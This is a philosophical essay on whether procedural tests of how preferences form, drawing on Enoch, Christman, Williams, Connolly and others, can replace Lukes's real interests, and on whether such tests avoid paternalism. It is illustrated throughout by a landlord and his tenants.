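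One repair would be to count a preference as deficient only if it also helps to keep the injustice going. The starving woman's preference does this because it spares her husband from demanding the food, and the robbed fox's does because he no longer asks for his grapes back. The condition would exclude the pianist, whose love of music does nothing for his kidnapper, and the converts and the activist, who threaten the systems that wronged them. It would suit a critic of domination, who wants to know how power sustains itself. It would not cover everything Enoch wants to include, because unjust means can also give people better preferences that serve no injustice. Bypassing might account for those. The result would combine two tests, and the critic would need evidence about a preference's effects as well as its origin.

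### The need for a theory of justice

Even with a clear account of the right way, we can't apply the test without knowing what counts as unjust. Enoch replies that we rarely need a complete theory, because we can rely on obvious injustices. That is true of slavery and debt bondage, but less so of the upbringing Mill described or of Enoch's example of a Mormon woman who willingly becomes a man's third wife. He acknowledges that liberals and some members of her community disagree deeply about whether its way of raising girls is unjust. The test can't help either side in such a dispute, since each will apply its own view of justice and reach the answer it already expected.

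If unequal schools, sexist advertising and inherited poverty are all injustices, as an expansive theory of justice holds, then injustice has helped to shape nearly everyone's preferences. Enoch accepts that many of our preferences may be far from fully autonomous, but says that this would be a problem with politics, not with his theory. This is easier to believe if autonomy comes in degrees, because a small injustice with a small effect would then reduce it only slightly. But he does not explain how to weigh the seriousness of an injustice against how much it contributed to the preference. A grave wrong may have contributed a little to one woman's wish to stay at home, while a minor wrong contributed a great deal to her sister's. If nearly everyone's preferences fell short of full autonomy, we would have to compare such cases to know whose were the most suspect.

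Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's account threatens to be circular. He imagines a society that offers women only caring roles and offers men roles that reward self-interest. The women grow up moderately altruistic and the men moderately selfish, so everyone likes the roles available to them. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether satisfying the women's preferences is good enough, or whether those preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew objects that nothing would then settle either question, even if we knew everything about the society.

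Enoch partly anticipates this. He says the injustice can't be the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, though it may be an earlier violation of someone's autonomy. The account is circular only if we judge a society by how well it satisfies people's preferences. We can avoid the circle by saying that women are entitled to enter any occupation, whether or not they want to, or that girls are entitled to as much food as their brothers. The starving woman's community may have wronged her in the second way before she had any opinion about it. But then we have to claim that she was owed the food whatever she now prefers, which is close to the claims about people's real interests that procedural tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

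## Whether a test of formation can do the work of real interests

Lukes used real interests for three purposes. He used them to detect power, by showing that somebody had shaped what people wanted. He also used them to show harm, since power can shape people's wants for their benefit too, and to identify what people would have wanted otherwise. Asking what these people would choose if they were free of that power seemed to serve all three purposes. A test of how a preference formed can help to detect power, but it cannot show harm and reveals little about what people would have wanted otherwise.

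### Four cases

The cases below differ in how the preference formed and in how things turned out for the person.

| | Good outcome for the person | Bad outcome for the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference formed autonomously** | A tenant compares rents in several towns, decides to join a tenants' association and gets her roof repaired. | A clerk who knows how few painters earn a living thinks about it for a year, leaves his job to paint, and ends up poor and ill. |
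| **Preference not formed autonomously** | A teacher secretly has a pupil hypnotized to hate tobacco, and she lives to ninety. | A tenant whose school punished every question about landlords gladly pays whatever hers demands, and goes short of food. |

A test of formation separates the upper row of the table from the lower, but not the left column from the right. The pupil and the deferential tenant fail it for the same reason, although only the tenant is worse off. Lukes's charge of domination fits only the tenant. To justify treating them differently, a critic has to say that hunger is bad for people and a long life is good for them, which no fact about hypnosis or schooling establishes.

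One could reply that autonomy is itself among a person's interests, so the teacher harmed the pupil too. But we would still have to weigh her loss of autonomy against the extra years of life, and the test provides no way to do so. The reply also doesn't apply to the painter, whose autonomy is intact.

Even the test's ability to detect power is limited, because a brain injury can bypass someone's judgement as thoroughly as a landlord can, so the test cannot identify power by itself. It does handle one kind of case better than a counterfactual does. Lukes imagines two parties acting on someone at the same time, either of whom would have been enough to change what that person does. Suppose the parish priest taught the tenant the same deference on Sundays as the school did during the week. Without the school she would still defer, so the landlord made no difference. Lukes still says that both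 parties exercised power, in what he calls the operative sense. A test of formation can support him, because it depends on what the school did to her and not on what would have happened without it. But although the landlord's power helped to form her preference, she would have wanted the same thing without him.

The test also helps answer whether rational persuasion is a form of power, a question Lukes left open. He was inclined to answer both yes and no, because someone who persuades you causes you to think differently, yet you accept the reasons autonomously. He saw no way to resolve this conflict, but Mele's notion of bypassing suggests one. If the landlord opens his accounts and convinces the tenant that repairs have become more expensive, he influences her through her own judgement rather than bypassing it, so her willingness to pay more is not suspect.

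Christman's test comes closest to identifying what the tenant would want instead, since it depends on what she would reject if she knew her history. But even if she would reject deference, the test doesn't establish what she would want in its place, which might be a lower rent, a farm of her own or a ticket to the city.

### Whether interests are just autonomous preferences

In 1978, R. A. Young attacked the link between autonomy and interests. Lukes had identified people's interests with what they would choose under relative autonomy, and Young thought this made sense only if autonomous people always prefer what is in their interests. He saw no compelling reason to believe that. It would mean, he wrote, that "only power causes men to act against their interests", but the painter seems to have acted against his own interests without anyone exercising power over him.

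*Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981) replies that Young badly misunderstood Lukes. It argues that people can act autonomously against their interests, but cannot have interests that "cannot be resolved into their autonomous preferences". A smoker who would rather live to see his grandchildren acts against his interest when he lights another cigarette, but living to see them is in his interest because he himself prefers it. The article also refuses to define interests as things that only an incompetent person would reject, so critics cannot easily infer that anyone who disagrees with them must be defective.

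This answers Young, but it means that if the painter would still rather be a poor painter than a comfortable clerk, his poverty does not count against his interests at all. The upper right cell of the table then contains only people who miscalculate or fail to do what they prefer. Lukes could accept this for interests understood as what people would choose, but not for interests in health and shelter.

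If interests are autonomous preferences, we also can't show that the tenant's deference harms her until we find out what she would autonomously prefer. The test of formation establishes only that her present preference isn't autonomous.

### Benton and West on who decides

That again raises Ted Benton's objection that the observer ends up deciding what the tenant's interests are. He pointed out in 1981 that even well-meaning observers must judge how she would feel or behave in conditions that do not exist and perhaps never will, and he called this "other-ascription of interests, and not self-ascription". He also asked why conditions of relative autonomy should have priority. The tenant might choose one thing if she were rich, another after a religious conversion and a third if she were well rested, and somebody has to decide which choice reveals her interests.

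Benton also doubted whether the imagined chooser is still the same person. A woman who grew up in a village without landlords would have had other friends, other habits and perhaps another religion. We might learn little about the tenant from her choices. Christman avoids this problem by imagining the tenant as she is now, reflecting on her past, but the school helped to make her who she is. The test has to remove enough of the landlord's influence that the choice is not his, but the more it removes, the less clear it is that the person choosing is still the tenant.

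Lukes answers Benton by saying that real interests vary with the researcher's purpose. In a theory of rational choice, for instance, they can be people's best interests given a wider set of options. The steelworkers of Gary faced a choice between clean air and jobs. On this view, their best interest was to have both, which would have required pollution controls throughout the United States so that no town lost by acting first. This helps explain why Gary did nothing for so long, but it is less helpful for a charge of domination, because two researchers with different purposes could reach opposite conclusions about the same steelworkers.

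Benton preferred to define power by people's capacity to achieve their objectives, without referring to real interests. An observer can often discover people's objectives without deciding what is good for them. But if the tenant's main objective is to please her landlord, she achieves it every time she pays the rent, so an observer can't tell from her objectives alone that anything is wrong.

The philosopher David West argued in *Inquiry* in 1987 that only the people concerned can ascribe interests to themselves. He thought that Lukes, despite his libertarian intentions, still left the social critic in the best position to identify an oppressed group's interests. West instead defined power as an unwanted intrusion on people's "formative practices", the activities through which they form and discover their interests. He meant practices that people actually engage in, not an idealized discussion,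 and that involve the whole person, not just the intellect. A village reading room, a choir or a strike committee would presumably qualify. If a landlord shuts the reading room and evicts whoever organized it, he has exercised power over the villagers, and we can say so without knowing what they would have decided there.

West thus keeps the job that a test of formation does best and leaves the other two to the villagers. The word "unwanted" creates a difficulty, because closing a reading room provokes complaints, but a landlord who opens a school may get only thanks. If the villagers welcome the school, its lessons are not an unwanted intrusion, even if they teach children never to question a rent. West could count the lessons as unwanted if the villagers would object once they understood them, but then an outsider would again have to answer a hypothetical question much like Christman's.

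### Experiencing both outcomes

The American political theorist William Connolly suggested a hypothetical question that is easier to connect with evidence. By his definition, which Lukes quotes with approval, policy x is more in a person's interest than policy y if the person, having experienced the results of both, "would choose x as the result he would rather have for himself". *Must Radicals be Marxists?* links this to John Stuart Mill's way of ranking pleasures, which relies on the judgment of competent people who have experienced both kinds.

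The words "for himself" help Connolly with cases of deep oppression. If the woman who goes hungry for her family spent a year eating as much as her husband, she might still choose to go hungry again for his sake. But if a researcher asked which result she would rather have for herself, she might well choose the full meals. Connolly could then say that hunger is against her interest while leaving open whether her wish to make the sacrifice is her own.

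His test therefore addresses whether someone is harmed and what the alternative would be, but not whether power was exercised over her. Someone who has never left a remote valley might prefer city life after trying both, even if only the mountains, and no exercise of power, had kept her from it.

Experience can also change the person who is supposed to compare. A woman who learns to read at forty cannot then find out what illiteracy is like for somebody who has never read. It is also not obvious what the experience should include, for example whether the hungry woman's neighbours shun her during her year of eating well.

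Connolly (1972), in *On 'Interests' in Politics*, recognizes that any definition of interests favours wants formed under certain conditions and can blind us to other considerations. His own definition favours wants that follow experience. But a lifelong vegetarian who refuses on principle to taste meat has a considered preference, and what she would choose after eating steak for a month seems a poor guide to it.

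### Acceptance that power has produced

In 2002 the English moral philosopher Bernard Williams developed what he called the critical theory test, which concerns people's acceptance of the system they live under. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes the problem behind the test, which is that people's readiness to accept a regime may be a product of the regime's power. Williams's basic principle is that the weaker party's acceptance of a justification for the stronger party's position does not make the arrangement legitimate if the basic cause of that acceptance is the stronger party's power.

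As it stands, that principle would exclude too much. Children learn geography from teachers who have power over them, and nobody concludes that they should doubt the maps. Williams therefore made the test depend on whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He described a series of reflections that might lead them to do so. Applied to the landlord's village, they would run roughly as follows:

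1. The tenants believe that their arrangement with the landlord is just.
2. They realize that they believe this only because the landlord's teachers trained them to.
3. They realize that the teachers have the authority to pronounce on the matter only if the arrangement is just.
4. They see that the teachers' own confidence has a perfectly good explanation that does not require the arrangement to be just.

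The tenants now have no reason to believe the lesson just because their teachers taught it. They still have reason to believe their geography lessons, because teachers have no obvious motive to teach geography that is unlikely to be true, and the lessons give the tenants other ways to check it.

Williams's argument improves on Christman's test in one respect, because it identifies a reason for the tenant to change her mind, whereas Christman's test depends partly on what she would feel. It also begins to separate teaching obedience from teaching kindness, which the bypassing test could not do for small children. A landlord gains from tenants' obedience whether or not he deserves it, but it is harder to name a ruling group whose position depends on children being kind. The argument also relies on the landlord's interests rather than the tenant's, and a researcher can find the landlord's interests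 in his rent book.

That advantage can tempt people to assume that the landlord caused whatever benefits him. Elster criticized Lukes for this, arguing that resignation may suit the rulers but we still need to know how it comes about. Williams accepted that showing who benefits is not enough to support a claim about causes.

The result of the test also depends heavily on the beliefs and standards the tenants use when they reflect. Williams saw that almost any belief would survive if they judged the school only by the beliefs it had given them, and that the test would achieve nothing distinctive if they used a completely foreign standard. He imagined them starting from their present beliefs and becoming more critical in stages, often after outside influence. This is a plausible account of how such changes happen, but it doesn't specify how many stages a belief has to survive.

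Williams then concluded that a system that fails in this way was unjust all along, even while everybody accepted it. The argument does not quite establish this, because the tenants have lost only the justification they learned at school, and there might be another. Their rents might, for example, pay for the dyke that keeps the river out. The test addresses beliefs about what is just, and wants do not always change with those beliefs. The tenants might stop believing that the landlord deserves deference and still crave his approval.

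Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that Williams's principle about acceptance does not fit with his political realism, which derives political norms from practices inherent to political life. If so, critics who use the test need another defence of the demand that power should not produce its own acceptance.

### Why outward acceptance is weak evidence

Applying these tests to a village or a caste requires first finding out whether its members really accept their position. James Scott, an American political scientist, collected evidence that many only pretend to. In an essay on everyday resistance, he lists the methods of people who cannot risk open defiance, including foot-dragging, false compliance, feigned ignorance and pilfering. His 1990 book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* compares what slaves, serfs and untouchables said in front of their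 masters with what they said among themselves. Their public deference was often a performance, and they spoke quite differently in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings. Scott's rule for such performances is "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask," as quoted in *Thought Provokers*, a set of reading notes.

If he is right, public acceptance is least informative where power is greatest, and many apparent cases of shaped preferences are not real ones. A tenant who bows to the landlord and curses him at home has an autonomous wish to be rid of him but is afraid to say so.

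Scott wanted to go further and reject most talk of false consciousness. He argued that subordinate groups could easily imagine the positions reversed. Slave and peasant revolts were fairly common and almost always failed, so if the rebels misjudged anything, they overestimated their chances. Lukes has two good replies. Most of Scott's evidence comes from societies with open and brutal coercion, where willing consent is perhaps least likely. And where no record of private talk survives, Scott assumes what he needs to show when he treats compliance as a tactic. Besides, the same person can pretend about one thing and sincerely believe another. A serf might hide his contempt for his master and still think that God had ordained masters.

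Scott's evidence is therefore consistent with power sometimes shaping wants, but it shows that a survey in which nine out of ten tenants speak well of the landlord is nearly worthless unless the tenants are sure he will never see their answers.

### What an investigator would have to observe

Secret ballots are an obvious remedy, and Lukes cites a study of an Indian village in which respect for age and the cohesion of castes declined gradually over five successive council elections. But people may vote against the old order because they have stopped pretending to accept it or because they have changed their minds. If everyone had been pretending, we might expect a sharp break at the first election. The gradual decline looks more like a change of mind, although people may need several elections before they trust the ballot.

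To apply Connolly's test, an investigator needs people who have lived under both arrangements, such as tenants who have rented from two landlords in neighbouring towns. The investigator would ask them, out of both landlords' hearing, which result they would rather have for themselves. Tenants who moved away and came back are especially useful, unless they returned only for an unrelated reason, such as caring for a parent. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago does not meet this standard, because it shows what similar people chose in a different city, not what the same people chose after trying both.

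Williams's test requires different observations. The investigator would have to establish who paid the teachers and what they taught, then find tenants who had learned these facts and see whether they gave up the belief. Ideally, nothing else would have changed, but the person who tells the tenants about the school usually wants them to draw a conclusion, and some may give up the belief to please this new teacher. Tenants would also respond differently from one another, and if six in ten changed their minds, Williams's question about what "they" would do would have no single answer.

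A test of formation needs evidence of how a preference was formed, such as school rules against asking questions, and some measure of how much that process affected the preference. Suppose 80 of every 100 pupils from the landlord's school grow up deferential, compared with 30 of every 100 from a school in a similar village that has no such rules. If the villages are comparable and the landlord's school never made anyone less deferential, about 50 of the 80 defer because of the school. That is strong evidence of power over the group. The comparison also gives a rough idea of what such pupils usually come to want elsewhere, but that information comes from the second village, not from the test itself.

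The comparison can go wrong if the second village has its own way of teaching deference. If another landlord had run its school on the same lines, 80 of its pupils might defer too. The difference between the villages would then disappear, although both schools were drilling children, and only evidence about what happened in the classrooms would reveal the drilling.

Raymond Wolfinger, who had worked with Dahl in New Haven, raised a similar problem for any theory that predicts how people would behave if left to themselves. When they behave otherwise, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and he thought researchers could not tell which. Evidence from the classroom reduces this problem by giving an independent reason to suspect power, but does not remove it, because what people would want without that power may still differ from what the critic expects. The anthropologist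 M. N. Srinivas found that low castes in India often rose by adopting the customs of Brahmins, although this was forbidden in theory. They plainly did not accept their own place, but many seem to have wanted a higher place in the hierarchy rather than its abolition.

Even the best of these comparisons describes only a group. About 30 of the 80 deferential pupils would have grown up deferential anyway, and the figures do not show which ones. A tenant who says she respects her landlord for her own reasons may be one of those 30, so an investigator who wants to contradict her needs evidence about her in particular.

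## Whether procedural tests avoid paternalism

Suppose the investigator does find evidence about this tenant in particular, such as a teacher's record of how he cured her of asking about rents. The investigator can then tell her that her respect for the landlord is not her own. Critics found it paternalistic when Lukes claimed to know people's real interests. A defender of procedural tests can reply that they make no such claim, and offer a short argument:

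1. Paternalism replaces a person's own view of what is good for them with somebody else's.
2. A procedural test requires no view of what is good for the person.
3. Using a procedural test is therefore not paternalistic.

Lukes did not think he needed this argument. In a passage Enoch quotes, he wrote that there is "nothing inherently illiberal or paternalist" about the concepts of real interests and false consciousness, if they are suitably refined. Anyone less sure of this has a reason to hope the argument works.

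Using a procedural test can mean reaching a verdict on a preference or acting on that verdict. Paternalism requires interference with what someone does or knows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies it by the justification for interfering, not by the kind of act. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare the patient is acting paternalistically, whereas a guard who locks a door to hold a thief is not. By that definition, an investigator who only explains to the tenant how her respect for the landlord developed is not being paternalistic, because nobody has interfered with her.

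The encyclopedia also explains that paternalism is disrespectful because the paternalist judges that someone is unable to decide for herself how best to pursue her own good. This makes the first premise look too narrow, since a person can make that judgment without having a rival view of her good. Anyone who tells the tenant that her preference doesn't count as hers is already doubting her ability to decide, whatever they think about rents.

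### From a failed test to interference

In the 1980s, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote about what he called soft paternalism, the view that the state may stop people from harming themselves if their choice is not voluntary enough to count as their own, or for as long as it takes to find out. Hard paternalism would also let the state overrule fully voluntary choices. In Mill's earlier example, the standard case for soft paternalism, a man is about to step on to a bridge that others know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought they could seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river.

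A soft paternalist needs a way to tell when a choice is not the person's own, and a procedural test provides one. Suppose the tenant gladly signs a lease at double the usual rent. An official discovers that the school taught her to be glad, and annuls the lease for her own good. The official has overruled her just as much as if he or she had appealed to the tenant's real interests.

Feinberg was attracted to the reply that soft paternalism is hardly paternalism at all, since it protects people only from what they have not really chosen. This is convincing in the bridge case, where the people who seize the man are acting on a wish he already has. If the bridge were merely risky, Mill would have them warn him and let him decide. But the tenant has heard about the school and still wants to sign, so if the official keeps the lease annulled, it can't be to find out what she wants.

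A better reply is that failing the test is no reason to interfere. The pupil whose teacher secretly had her hypnotized to hate tobacco also fails it, but nobody would propose making her smoke. Pettigrew describes Enoch as holding that choices with an autonomy deficit lose the usual protection against interference. Enoch denies that this amounts to permission to interfere. He thinks the deficit weakens, or perhaps removes, one important reason for leaving people alone, but anyone who wants to interfere still needs a positive reason to do so. He calls even this conclusion dangerous, but accepts it.

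The official might interfere because the tenant's willingness to pay double drives up her neighbours' rents, which would not be a paternalistic reason. But an official who interferes for her own good must believe that paying double is bad for her, and no procedural test could have established that. The argument is therefore sound for someone who uses the test only to judge where her preference came from, but not for someone who overrules her for her own good, because that person has added a view of her good to the test.

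### Speaking for the person

Some tests depend on how a person would respond in hypothetical conditions, and these raise a different worry. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1959) described how the wish to be one's own master can turn into a justification for tyranny. People who struggle with their passions come to see themselves as divided between a part that ought to rule and a part that needs discipline. They call the ruling part the "real" self and identify it with reason, or with a larger body such as a church, a class or a state. Somebody who claims to speak for people's real selves can then ignore what those people say, and even torture them on behalf of those selves.

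Berlin accepted that one person may know better than another what is good for them, and that coercing people for their own benefit is sometimes justifiable. A paternalist who argues this way admits to overruling someone. Berlin objected to the further claim that because something is good for people, they have in some sense already chosen it, so nobody is coercing them. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose.

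Frankfurt's test ranks some of a person's desires above others, but it leaves little room for others to claim to speak for her, because it depends on volitions that she actually has and can usually report. Christman's test depends on whether she would repudiate her preference if she reflected on its history. A tenant cannot settle that by saying that she respects her landlord, because an observer can always reply that she would think differently if she knew more.

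Christman could reply that his test does not establish what the tenant would want in place of deference, so an impersonator would have to make that up. He could add that the woman imagined reflecting is still the tenant, with her own attachments, and not a perfectly rational being. The more the observer improves her, the less this second point helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about moral theories that ground obligations in people's own reflection. If we imagine those people as perfectly reasonable, even someone who believes that values are objective and independent of anyone's choice can describe those values as self-imposed.

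A related argument is meant to show that imagined choices do no work at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets it out before replying to it. Applied to the tenant, it runs as follows:

1. We may discount her deference because she would reject it on reflection.
2. She would reject it on reflection because of certain reasons, such as the harm it does her.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
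4. We may therefore discount her deference because of the harm it does her, and her imagined rejection adds nothing.

If this is right, a hypothetical test is only a roundabout way of asserting what is good for people. Enoch answers with the case of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion but, as a Christian Scientist, would refuse it if she were awake. Even if the doctor thinks her religious doctrine is false, the fact that she would refuse gives the doctor some reason to withhold the blood. Any other deep commitment that led her to refuse would count in the same way. So a hypothetical choice can matter even to people who see no merit in the reasons for it.

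An honest observer should sometimes find that people would, on reflection, keep preferences the observer dislikes, which gives a rough check on impersonation. If a reformer studies forty deferential tenants and reports that all forty would come to share the reformer's opinion of landlords, the reformer has probably substituted that opinion for the tenants' own.

Even an accurate prediction has less force when the person can answer and does. Enoch points out that when a woman refuses sex, no completion of the sentence "she said no, but she would have consented if..." makes the sex permissible. The doctor had to imagine the patient's answer because the patient could not give one, but the official who annuls the lease is using an imagined answer to set aside the tenant's real one.

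### Values in the standard of reflection

A procedural test can favour one way of living over another even if it sets no limit on what people prefer. Christman reports the objection that theories of autonomy describe some people much better than others, and so favour certain personalities, values and social positions. Critics say that an emphasis on reviewing one's commitments overrates change and mobility. A consultant who reconsiders her marriage every year would do better on a test that required such reviews than a farmer's wife who thinks it disloyal to question hers, even if the histories of the two marriages were equally good.

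Standards of rationality cause similar problems in medicine. A patient with anorexia may reason consistently, understand the risks and still refuse to eat, so she may well pass a procedural test that is applied strictly. A doctor who calls her incompetent mainly because of what she refuses is no longer using a procedural test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an aversion like hers might by its nature undermine the judgement that she is competent, and that the bioethicists Dive and Newson have used such cases to argue for substantive accounts of autonomy.

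Christman's test is less demanding, since the farmer's wife need not review her marriage as long as she would not be alienated from it if she did. This removes most of the bias towards restless people. The test still depends on values, because somebody has to decide how much consistency or information is enough, and a low threshold would count cases like the anorexic patient's as autonomous.

Proceduralists could also admit to holding one value, that people should live by preferences of their own. This is a much thinner commitment than an opinion about marriages or convents. But Enoch holds that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, a better one, so for him this value is a view about what is good for people. On his view the second premise needs an exception, and even a thin value is enough for paternalism. A government might send the farmer's wife to compulsory classes on life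 choices so that her marriage would become more truly hers. It would be overruling her for her own good, in this case her autonomy. A critic who uses the test only as evidence of somebody's power over her can avoid this, because evidence of power is worth having whether or not autonomy makes lives better.

### Who has to take the test

Disabled people report levels of welfare no lower than other people's, and sometimes higher. Begon notes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that this surprises people without disabilities so much that researchers have called it the "disability paradox". Many disabled people also refuse cures and oppose screening pregnancies for their conditions. One explanation is that they have adapted to a misfortune, so their contentment is no evidence of how well their lives are going. This explanation is suspiciously convenient for people who have never been disabled,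 because it lets them keep their opinion of disability and discount the views of those who know what it is like.

Begon warns that unjustified mistrust of a group that is already rarely heard can be a serious epistemic injustice, a wrong to people as sources of knowledge. She cites Elizabeth Barnes, who thinks that misapplying the idea of adaptive preferences can "simply entrench pre-existing biases". Uma Narayan in 2002 and Serene Khader in 2011 objected to a similar tendency among Western feminists to regard women in poorer countries as "dupes of patriarchy" and so feel free to ignore what they wanted. Religious minorities have the same complaint. A young woman who keeps her parents' strict faith may have to explain herself to outsiders, while an atheist raised by atheists seldom does, though both learned their views at the same age and in much the same way.

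Proceduralists can reply that this misuses the test, and that applying it evenly would correct the problem. Many people without disabilities dread life in a wheelchair because of films and other people's pity, and have never examined that dread. It deserves at least as much suspicion as a wheelchair user's contentment. Begon adds that almost everyone has some preferences for reasons they cannot see, so having such preferences is not a sign of a defective mind.

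Nobody can test every preference, so someone must judge which ones to test. Begon compares an unconsidered preference to undergo female genital cutting with an unconsidered preference not to undergo it. Both would fail a test that required reflection, yet hardly anyone thinks the second needs investigating. Khader rejected procedural accounts partly because they cast doubt on preferences that are not "worthy of public interrogation". Rosa Terlazzo holds that a useful account must explain which preferences deserve social suspicion, and must leave out those that have nothing to do with fighting oppression.

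That is sensible advice for anyone with limited time. But the two women came to their preferences in the same way, and differ in what they want and in what cutting does to people. An investigator who questions only the first woman is using the content of a preference to decide whom to test, even if the test itself ignores content. This is a bigger problem for the argument than any hidden value in the standard of reflection, because changing the standard would not fix it.

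A partial remedy is to start with the powerful. An investigator could look for preferences that benefit someone who had the means to shape them. The landlord's rent book and the bills for his school would be enough to identify the tenants, without any view about what is good for them. Disabled people would not be fully exempt from scrutiny, since a town council that saves money on ramps gains from their contentment, but the investigator would at least question the council first.

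Begon proposes instead that we ask what a preference is being used as evidence for. People can judge reliably how well their lives are going but still be wrong about what justice entitles them to. If a wheelchair user says her life is good, we can believe her without concluding that the council owes her no ramps. This avoids doubting her about her own life, which would be especially insulting, and it stops the council from using her contentment as an excuse.

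Enoch is less worried about insult. He says that philosophers who discuss such preferences are looking for true answers, and that whether to publicize those answers is a separate question. If publicizing them would do harm, that is a reason not to do it. This is a reasonable reply for academic discussion, but a welfare office that adopts the theory will record its judgments in people's files, and most of those people will be poor.

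### Authorship and the last word

Enoch's daughter sometimes withholds the salt at dinner because she is concerned about his health. In the 2017 article, Enoch imagines insisting that it is his body and his life, and that he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake and bland food doesn't stop him from shaping his own life. He loses sovereignty, which is having the last word, but keeps non-alienation, which depends on living by one's own deep commitments.

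Interference can serve non-alienation while violating sovereignty. If a weak-willed man is deeply committed to giving up drink and his friends lock him in on a Friday night, they may bring his life closer to his commitments, but they have still made a decision that was his to make. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes answer a concern about non-alienation, as with the unconscious patient, but never a concern about sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is a person's own to make, the fact that they would have decided differently in other conditions is "neither here nor there".

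This distinction explains why a preference can fail a test of autonomy and still deserve protection. Enoch thinks that when the woman gives her food to her husband and sons and goes hungry, her choice lacks the value of authorship, because injustice shaped the preference behind it. But giving away the food does not violate her sovereignty, and preventing her from doing so might. He adds that there are practical reasons for restraint, since interventions have drawbacks and at best partly succeed.

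Mill's discussion of Mormon polygamy in 1859 is a good test of the distinction. The Mormons had retreated to a remote desert, and one writer had proposed a "civilizade" to end their marriages. Mill detested polygamy, which he thought chained half the community, but he opposed the use of force. He said the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as women entered marriage anywhere else. Enoch calls this a disturbing failure because Mill treats the women's consent as settling the matter, without asking what had shaped their wills. Enoch thinks Mill's conclusion may still be right.

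That criticism is a little hard on Mill, who did say what had shaped the women's preferences. He thought that custom taught women everywhere to regard marriage as "the one thing needful", so that many would rather be one of several wives than no wife. Besides consent, he required that the Mormons attack nobody and let anyone who was dissatisfied leave freely, and he noted that the women had not asked outsiders for help. He accepted that people who disapproved could send missionaries.

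Mill's conditions make sense as protections for sovereignty. A woman who becomes a man's third wife because her upbringing left her unable to imagine anything else may not be the author of that choice, but the decision to enter or leave the marriage is still hers. Enoch agrees that ignoring her decision seems to violate her sovereignty, and that sovereignty is especially important in politics. He adds that sovereignty may be somewhat easier to outweigh when it is the only kind of autonomy at stake. The freedom to leave is also worth less than Mill supposed if a woman's upbringing has ensured that she will never be dissatisfied.

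One can respect her decision without approving of the choices she had. Enoch says that if she would rather be a third wife than live with the stigma of being single, she has consented to the marriage over the stigma, but not to living in a community that offers her nothing else.

It is harder to explain why having the last word should matter when somebody else has shaped what a person wants. Enoch left open in 2017 whether sovereignty has value of its own or matters only because it usually goes together with non-alienation. If the latter, it gives the third wife very little protection, since in her case the two do not go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better foundation. Adults who can still consider their options and choose are above a threshold, and we owe it to them to treat them as autonomous even about a choice we know to be under heavy pressure. Overruling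 them for their own good shows them less respect than letting them make their own mistakes, though it might occasionally be right. There is also a political reason to keep sovereignty separate. If people had the last word only on preferences with a clean history, somebody would have to certify the histories, and the landlord would probably do so in his own village.

### Criticising, reforming and overriding

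Whether the charge of paternalism applies depends on what somebody does with the verdict that a preference is not the person's own.

A critic can use a procedural test against the landlord. He paid a teacher to punish questions about rents, so he cannot defend himself by pointing out how gladly his tenants pay. Enoch makes a similar point about a music lover who gives away her instruments after someone has lied to her about her talent. He thinks her permission may not have its full force, even if the person who takes the instruments was not the liar. Criticizing the landlord in this way isn't paternalistic, because the tenant remains free to bow, pay and vote as she likes. She may still find the criticism insulting, and the complaints about selective suspicion still apply.

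Punishing the landlord, rather than criticising him, can affect her too. Enoch says that if the state banned people from accepting instruments that a music lover freely wished to give away, both she and they could complain. A law that sends polygamous husbands to prison ends marriages that some of the wives want to keep. It is paternalistic towards those wives if its purpose is to rescue them from a life they have chosen, even though only their husbands go to prison. If the law is instead meant to punish men for wronging women, it is not paternalistic, though the wives may still have a complaint.

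The verdict can also be a reason to change the conditions in which preferences form. Enoch suggests that the state may have a standing duty to provide the conditions of an autonomous life, including enough good options. If so, the state failed the hungry woman before she decided who gets the food. Opening a second school in the village, or ensuring that wives have their own money, adds options without removing any, so it is not paternalistic towards any adult.

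Mill's proposal for schooling shows how neutral such a reform can be. He wanted the state to require every child to pass public examinations and to fine fathers whose children failed, but parents would choose the school. On religion and politics, examiners could ask which opinions people held and on what grounds, but not which were true. A Mormon girl would learn what other people thought about marriage without any official telling her that her parents were wrong. Her parents might object, but the reform overrules them for her benefit, not theirs. It is paternalistic towards the girl only in the harmless sense that all schooling is, since somebody has to decide what a six-year-old learns.

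Reforms become paternalistic when they take options away from adults for their own good. Mill thought that taxing alcohol solely to discourage drinking differed only in degree from banning it, and the same objection would apply to a heavy fee for third marriages. Nudges, which steer people's choices while leaving every option open, are harder to classify. For example, a reformer might enrol all tenants in an association unless they opted out. *How nudging upsets autonomy* argues that nudging need not violate either sovereignty or non-alienation, but that it breaks the connection between them. A tenant might end up in an association that suits her deepest commitments, and she could have opted out, but her membership would not result from exercising her right to decide. A charity that hired a hypnotist to rid her of deference would do something worse, because it would bypass her judgement for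 her own good. Her new independence would also fail the same test as her old deference.

The official who annuls the lease is fully open to the charge of paternalism. Finding that the tenant's preference is not autonomous may weaken one objection to overruling her, but the official still overrules her because hunger is bad for her, and what she signs is her decision. If annulling the lease is right, it is because paternalism is sometimes right, and the official should defend it as paternalism, by weighing the hunger it prevents against the decision it takes from her. Berlin would have preferred that defence to the claim that her real self had never signed. Enoch remarks that when we cannot tell whether a preference is autonomous, non-interference is not always clearly the safer mistake, and it plainly is not if the woman who gives away her food is close to starving.

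## Evidence on whether endorsement can be produced

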